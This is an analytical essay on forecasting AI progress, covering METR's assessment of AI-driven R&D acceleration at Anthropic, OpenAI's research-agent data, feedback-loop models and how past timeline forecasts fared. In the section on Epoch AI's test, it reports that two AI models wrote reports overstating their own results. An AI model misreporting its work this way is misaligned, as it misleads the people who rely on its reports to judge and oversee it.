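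The single S-curve proved wrong very soon. The product of S-curves is harder to judge. Under the theorem, doubling times should get longer if the set of technologies is fixed, but they have become shorter. OpenAI's base models, which were supposed to be past their fastest growth, began to improve quickly again in 2026. Defenders of the model can reply that some new technology has arrived, which the theorem allows. But because the model can fit any acceleration by adding another curve, it can't be used to predict when progress will slow.

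Its dates allow one test. If reasoning passed its inflection point on 6 June 2026 and nothing new came along, horizons could at most quadruple after that date. Doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach that limit by mid-January 2027. If they keep growing at that pace through spring 2027, either the reasoning curve has a later midpoint than Ge and colleagues estimated or something else is now contributing.

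The idea behind the theorem is still useful to a forecaster, because steady growth in the total can hide a series of separate advances, none of which guarantees the next. The 2024 jump in the ECI looks very much like the early growth of a new technology, and it came when OpenAI's base models had stalled.

### Why loss and capability scores disagree

o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's internal index with almost the same pretraining loss, largely because of reasoning training. Epoch AI's public version of the index puts o3 at 147 and GPT-4o at 128, so the gap isn't specific to Anthropic's scoring. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the gap corresponds to a roughly 15-fold increase in time horizon.

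The events of 2026 are more puzzling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a break in OpenAI's loss in February, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar score, shows a matching break.

A rough calculation shows how large the missing break in the ECI trend should have been. GPT-4.5 had a loss about 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored about 9 ECI points higher, and neither had gone through reasoning training. At that rate, each 0.01 reduction in loss adds about 3 points. Since February, OpenAI's loss has been falling by an extra 0.134 a year, which would add about 40 points a year to a trend of about 15. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on one pair of models, and GPT-4.5 may have benefited from other improvements, but even a quarter of the effect should be visible.

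Part of the answer could be that the two series cover different companies. The loss figures are OpenAI's, whereas Anthropic now holds the record on the ECI. The problem remains, though, because nostalgebraist finds only one break in OpenAI's own scores, in 2024.

On 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a short research note. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use additional output, as well as in how well they predict text. A model that uses additional output well gains more from each extra page of written reasoning. Progress in this ability can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. The researchers think the balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Both the ECI and the MCI let models write as much as they need.

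The first half of this is easy to accept, since it describes what happened between GPT-4o and o3. But to explain 2026, we must also assume that progress in using output slowed at about the time the loss began to fall faster. The two changes may have a common cause, since a lab has a limited number of chips and researchers. If OpenAI moved some of them from RL back to pretraining, the loss would fall faster while progress in using output slowed.

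Letting models write as much as they need could also hide an improvement. Suppose an older model needs 50 pages of reasoning to solve a problem and a model with a better base needs 10. If the test allows 50 pages, both get the same score, and the improvement appears only in the second model's lower running cost.

Researchers could easily test this version of the explanation by giving OpenAI's models from before and after February 2026 the same tasks with the same output limit. If the note is right, a break should appear in the scores when the limit is tight and fade as it loosens. The note reports no such experiment, according to Techkoll, and METR presents the idea as a hypothesis that has had less review than its full reports.

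Two other explanations are possible. The fall in loss may be partly specific to OpenAI's own code, the only text on which the company measured it. The hardest benchmarks may also no longer separate the strongest models, which would make a real acceleration look smaller than it was. METR's trouble measuring horizons above 16 hours shows how quickly a test can reach that point.

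## Evidence from inside the labs on whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that its causes will keep growing as they did before. If AI models have begun to speed up the research that produces better models, that assumption fails, and forecasts based on past trends will be too low because each new model will help to bring the next one sooner. But if the recent speed-up is an illusion, or came from a change that labs can make only once, a forecaster who extends the latest and steepest part of the trend will expect too much. The trend line looks the same in each case, so outsiders need data from inside the labs to tell them apart, and they got some in the autumn of 2026.

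### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

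Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The public part of their case uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

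Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster.

A forecast depends heavily on which slope the forecaster extends. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Two forecasts that start from the same model but use these different slopes will be 14 points apart after a year. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, that is about three doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of eight.

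### What METR put it down to

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

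The researchers interviewed gave different accounts. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay noticed that a third researcher's "favored interpretation" appears in the assessment only as a redacted non-AI factor.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff also said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in giving calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that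 this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's own estimate of the overall speed-up was close to METR's. In a public document in August, Anthropic said the factor had not yet reached 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

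### What a doubled pace would require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

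That reading is reasonable, but METR's central estimate is almost exactly on the line and its range extends well below it. The second condition is easier to meet because it requires only a plausible cause.

Cotra then works out how much AI must be helping individual researchers. In this model, capability depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each contributes 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. If the total doubles to 4 while compute still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3 times as much as before. If algorithms had been supplying two-thirds of the progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

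Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally,

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

and tripling the output with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today might be about 10, which is near the 12 that staff reported.

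This agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR gave the poll little weight, and the other number depends heavily on the square root. If labour had a weight of one-third instead of one-half, the range would be 8 to 27, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The doubling also looks demanding under the standard estimates, which put the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency at 15-fold a year. Twice that pace on a logarithmic scale is 225-fold a year, so if compute still grew fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 45-fold.

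A tenfold gain in labour is an extreme claim. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold gain would mean that AI tools were as useful to Anthropic as having staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. Anyone who still finds a fourfold gain very unlikely can reverse Cotra's argument and conclude that AI probably didn't cause most of the doubling.

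### Did Anthropic's reinforcement learning arrive late?

nostalgebraist offers another cause. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up of 2024, since agents were not yet good enough. The usual explanation is large-scale RL. Anthropic's later break has much the same shape, so it may be the same gain reaching Anthropic a year or so later.

METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a lab can keep its total training compute on trend while moving a growing share of it into RL. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw compute figures for each area of training, so its staff could presumably judge how well the theory fits, but outsiders can't.

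Two things count against nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the explanation only works if Anthropic began RL early but scaled it up late. Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have started falling faster in 2026, which late RL can't explain.

### A jump and a gentler slope

Another possibility is that a single strong model changed the trend. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family above Opus, previously its largest. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a one-off jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also rises afterwards, to 1.63 times its earlier value. The figure is 1.69 in a version that leaves out the smaller Sonnet models and starts the new slope ten weeks after an early Mythos became available.

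Mowshowitz says the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, which someone could argue for by looking only at released models. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay's charts show how much depends on which models go into the fit. Opus models alone have lately been gaining 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Both can't continue, since Opus would soon overtake its larger sibling. dprkay suspects that Anthropic is using Mythos to train the smaller models, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. A forecaster who took the Opus line at face value would be extending a temporary gain.

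dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. The error bars are wide enough, dprkay concedes, that the pattern could be noise.

The rival explanations make different predictions:

| Evidence | AI assistance | Late RL gain | Jump at Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores in 2027 | keep getting steeper | keep the present slope, then flatten as RL matures | rise about 1.6 times as fast as before Mythos |
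| Algorithmic efficiency | improves faster in pretraining and RL | improves faster mainly in RL | improves only moderately faster |
| RL's share of training compute | may stay the same | grew sharply from late 2025 | may stay the same |
| Other labs with similar agents | speed up at about the same time | sped up when they scaled their own RL | speed up when they train a larger model |

The explanations can also all be true at once. They all predict rapid progress over the next few months and differ only in what they predict after that, so they are hardest to tell apart during those months.

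Anthropic already has the data for the second and third rows. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. Monthly figures for RL, going back to 2024, would be the most useful for testing nostalgebraist's theory. Results on tests that RL has not targeted would also help. WeirdML is one candidate. It showed no acceleration in 2024, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it and could easily have missed a break. If Anthropic's later break appears equally on such tests, RL is a less likely cause.

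On the last row, the evidence so far favours nostalgebraist, who finds no second break in OpenAI's scores like the one in Anthropic's. But OpenAI's researchers began to rely heavily on agents only in mid-2026, and faster research takes months to show up in a finished model.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published much more about its agents than Anthropic has. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although OpenAI notes that its compute had grown too.

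Most of this agent activity is writing code, giving technical help and monitoring training runs, and little of it is high-level planning. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these activity figures, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

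OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from 18 November, found that AI agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

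The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such figures discredit the popular charts of AI progress. He converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with data from OpenAI and from the documentation of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For the same models, the converted horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model from any lab as of 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

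Much of the largest gap comes from the conversion. METR's longest measured horizon in November was about 27 hours at 50% success, not 80%. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the same ratio would give today's best model an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. A figure of 26.7 hours is thus some five times too high even for METR's own tasks. The table compares rough estimates for METR's tasks and OpenAI's:

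| Tasks | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's, best public model | 27 hours | about 5 hours |
| OpenAI's internal research | about 2 hours | about 12 minutes |

The 2-hour figure comes from a fit to the 46% success rate and the 12-minute horizon. On these numbers, real research is harder for AI than METR's tasks by a factor of about 13 at 50% success and 25 at 80%. The gap is still large, which supports Naam's main point that people should not treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand to AI at work.

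Naam has since addressed three objections. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, which the 27-hour figure supports. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data. That could explain part of the 133 and 177 figures, which are based on the best model from any lab, but not the 33 and 41 figures.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Even a modest share of impossible requests could account for much of the gap at 80%. If 15% were impossible, perhaps because the data is missing or the idea is wrong, agents would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the measured 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, without any change in the model. The 50% horizon would fall by only about a third.

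Familiarity also affects how long a task takes. A job that takes OpenAI's own staff two hours might take a day for the newcomers whom METR times. And researchers hand over harder work as models improve, which slows growth in the measured horizon. This change in the tasks may explain some of the slow growth between June and October, which Naam treats as evidence that AI is improving much less quickly than forecast.

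Even so, the OpenAI data is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in labour. If researchers' work consisted of tasks that agents finish 46% of the time, and people redid every failure from scratch, the work would still take 54% as long as before. Researchers would work at most 1.85 times as fast, even if checking took no time. The real gain could be larger, because a failed attempt often leaves something useful and a short correction can fix it. But a tenfold gain would require AI to save 90% of researchers' time. Anthropic's best internal model may save that much, but the company's published data doesn't show it.

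### Can AI invent a training method by itself?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can do AI research themselves, rather than only help researchers. It asked two models to find a better training method and compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results.

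The test is more useful than internal surveys and task logs in one respect, because it measures an improvement in training instead of the activity around it. But it covers only one research problem, and newer models have replaced the two it tested. Two later models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent one. The test also set a high bar, since a method that people adopt is one of the few ideas that worked out of many, and most human researchers trying to match it might fail too.

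The result fits METR's findings at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff had seen "signs of life". Models that can't invent a good method may still help someone with that ability test five ideas in the time it used to take to test one.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

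Better models do more research, which finds more improvements, which make better models. Whether this loop keeps accelerating progress depends on how much each round of improvement adds in the next. As a simplified example, suppose a 10-point improvement leads to research that adds 2 points, which leads to another 0.4, and so on. The gains shrink each round, and the total approaches 12.5 points. If each round added at least as much as the one before, the loop would sustain itself.

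In September, before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplified example, that means each round yields between a tenth and a fifth as much as the previous one.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes METR's findings are correct and argues that they strengthen the link from better models to more research labour more than any other link in the loop. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, and Davidson would have expected a rise of that size to add much less labour than METR's findings imply.

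Davidson changes his mind only slightly about the next link, from labour to total research effort. If experiments were a severe bottleneck, extra labour would hardly have helped while training compute stayed on its old trend. The evidence counts against that extreme view, but not against the milder one Davidson favours, in which scarce compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger runs. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, a finding that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

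Davidson thinks the last link, from research effort to better models, looks a little stronger because non-AI factors seem to have made progress easier in late 2025. One such factor would be nostalgebraist's theory that RL suddenly gave Anthropic more improvement for the same effort. If that is right, AI assistance explains less of the progress.

Someone who accepts that progress has sped up but denies that AI supplied the labour must therefore believe that research effort now yields more than before, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. A higher yield would strengthen the last link in the loop, though a one-time gain from RL would do so only until labs had used it up. Davidson considers an accelerating loop more likely than before but thinks that it "could still go either way". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress much faster even if the loop can't sustain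 itself.

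## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Many older forecasts about AI have reached their target dates, and most of them underestimated progress. Those that overestimated it came mainly from company leaders and from researchers who already thought AI was moving unusually fast. It is too early to check forecasts that AI will keep speeding up its own development.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

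In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) made the broadest comparison, checking 18 months of forecasts against what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

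Many of these forecasts come from a panel called LEAP. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel will ask AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities over three years. Todd joined in August 2025, so he could also score his own answers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
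| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

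Todd was more optimistic than most people on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was off by even more than his. He had expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, and they came close to that more than three years early.

Forecasts were most wrong about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. A year later the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put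 the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

Todd attributes his low forecasts partly to the trend speeding up in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. If time horizons grow tenfold a year and the old rate was 3.3-fold, a forecast halfway between the two on a log scale is about three times too low after two years.

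### Limits of Todd's scoring

Todd has a stake in the finding that nearly everyone was too cautious. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he also published the forecasts he himself got most wrong.

His choice of questions matters more, because most of them concern benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to measure and have grown very fast. The benchmarks also tend to rise together, so a few misses on them are not independent evidence. The cautious forecasters did well on slower-moving questions. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, as did Todd, and there has been none.

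The scoring date also biases the results. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 can already be proven too low if the score has passed it, but it can't be proven too high until the year ends. Todd's forecast that the leading labs' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year, for example, may turn out to be too high. A count made in October will therefore include too few overestimates, though this can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

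### Forecasts only a year ahead

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. A little over a third of them also gave usable 80% ranges, which should contain the outcome four times in five.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
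| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

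Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. But the ranges did much worse on revenue. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the true figure of about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

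The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the forecasters' ranges missed the actual result. Individual forecasters were too confident, but some forecast too high and others too low, so their errors cancelled out in the median.

These forecasters were unusual in that most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their boldness helped on FrontierMath, where they predicted a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later did for the end of 2026, but they overestimated both SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about AI. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later.

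### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. Labs were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and beginning much larger training runs, which might have raised the time horizon METR measures for AI models to 8 hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

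In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. The length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, but he suspected that OpenAI's release of o3 had caused a one-time jump. He therefore forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

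That correction went too far. The table starts from GPT-5's horizon and applies each doubling time until METR's measurement of November 2026.

| Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 11 hours |
| 170 days (Greenblatt's forecast) | 16 hours |
| 135 days (early 2025) | 26 hours |
| METR's measurement | 27 hours |

METR's figure comes from a newer set of tasks, so the close match with 135 days is partly luck, but the faster pace clearly lasted. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 8-hour horizon in February 2026, about six months later than Greenblatt had thought plausible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how that model beat his expectations just after he had raised them for its predecessor.

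AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions that had come due by August 2026 and counts only one as correct, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It marks three predictions by company leaders as missed: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

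The Ledger picks the most publicized predictions, and by marking each one a hit or a miss, it treats a delay of a few months the same as a complete failure. Amodei's prediction was wrong about the world's code in 2025, but by mid-2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. Programmers began to trust agents with whole projects in December 2025, just before Altman's deadline. Todd's rule of allowing up to an extra year fits both cases fairly well, but not Musk's prediction, which is now almost a year late.

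Anthropic's official forecast, made to the US government in March 2025 and now nearly due, was that AI would be as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expressed doubt about that date. AI has since improved at mathematics fast enough to make the forecast look less strange, but the forecast also covers biology and engineering.

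*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of fast progress, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to roughly 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. *AI 2027* predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

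*AI 2027* is based on the single year its writers considered most likely, but their median dates were later, so we should expect progress to fall somewhat behind the scenario. Even so, Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

### Later, then earlier

The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* introduced a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Marcus responded to the group's later dates in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Kokotajlo had conceded that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported.

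In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that opinion reversed just as he was finishing a video on why experts expected AGI later than before. In October 2025 most people found AI agents too unreliable to use. By December, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, tens of thousands of programmers were praising them. He notes that opinion about AI has often swung like this, somewhat independently of the technology.

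In April 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) began to move its forecasts earlier again. It was forecasting when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave faster growth in METR's time horizons as one reason. Another reason was that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

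In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest shift towards earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before that, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

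The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group inferred that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In their model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. They had delayed their forecasts in December largely because they had come to expect a smaller speed-up from AI before it could do all of the research itself.

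The group's new dates depend on METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, AI's 80% share of the increase would be a speed-up of only about 1.24 times, and the group would have had much less reason to change its dates.

Lifland and colleagues got one of their estimates, February 2027, by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Those futures may be a poor guide to what follows, because they are rare outcomes of a model that had just failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

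Forecasters can also overcorrect towards faster progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, but METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests that her January prediction was only a little low.

### Different milestones

Others also revised their forecasts in November. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected more revisions, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030, but also found many sceptics.

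The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its respondents answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and assumed the milestone would arrive this century. The table shows their answers beside the newer ones.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 |
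| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | the same | 2050 |

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. AI research is one occupation, whereas the institute's milestone depends on whichever occupation takes AI the longest. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone is about as demanding as the institute's, since it requires AI to beat top experts, not just very good professionals. Most of the 20-year difference between those two forecasts must therefore be real disagreement.

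Dates can also make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50% that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. If no such AI appears by then, that will favour Erdil only modestly, because he gave that outcome about 80% and Kokotajlo gave it a little under 50%.

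### Three kinds of error

The most common error in this record is to predict that a trend will continue but misjudge its rate. Todd's benchmark forecasts, the revenue forecasts and Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time all underestimated the rate, while *AI 2027* overestimated it.

Sometimes forecasters instead miss a break in the trend. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering the survey about 2025, and o3's reported score raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. METR's finding at Anthropic may be another missed break, if it holds up.

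Some forecasts also named the right capability but the wrong date. AI reached Greenblatt's 8-hour horizon about six months later than he predicted, but it apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem 28 years before the researchers' median date. Company leaders tended to predict dates that were too early, while academic researchers tended to predict dates that were too late.

Outcomes fell within the stated ranges about as often as they should have on one-year benchmark questions, but the ranges did badly on revenue. There is less evidence about forecasts over longer periods. By Todd's count, outcomes fell within his ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were far too low.

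Many of the slope errors began with a break in the trend that forecasters had seen but didn't expect to last. Their doubts were reasonable, because the right slope is hard to estimate just after a jump. At the end of 2025, the FrontierMath score was 40.7%. Extending the past year's rise along an S-curve would have predicted 96% for the end of 2026 if the starting point was the 2% that models scored before o3, but 60% if it was o3's 24%, announced days before 2025 began. The score reached 94% in September 2026.

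## The 2008 financial crisis: why the indicators did not warn, and how far the comparison holds

Economists, like AI forecasters, often extend past trends, and before the financial crisis of 2008 they extended one that was about to break. Several of the institutions involved later investigated their own mistakes, and their reports explain what the economists watched, what they ignored and why.

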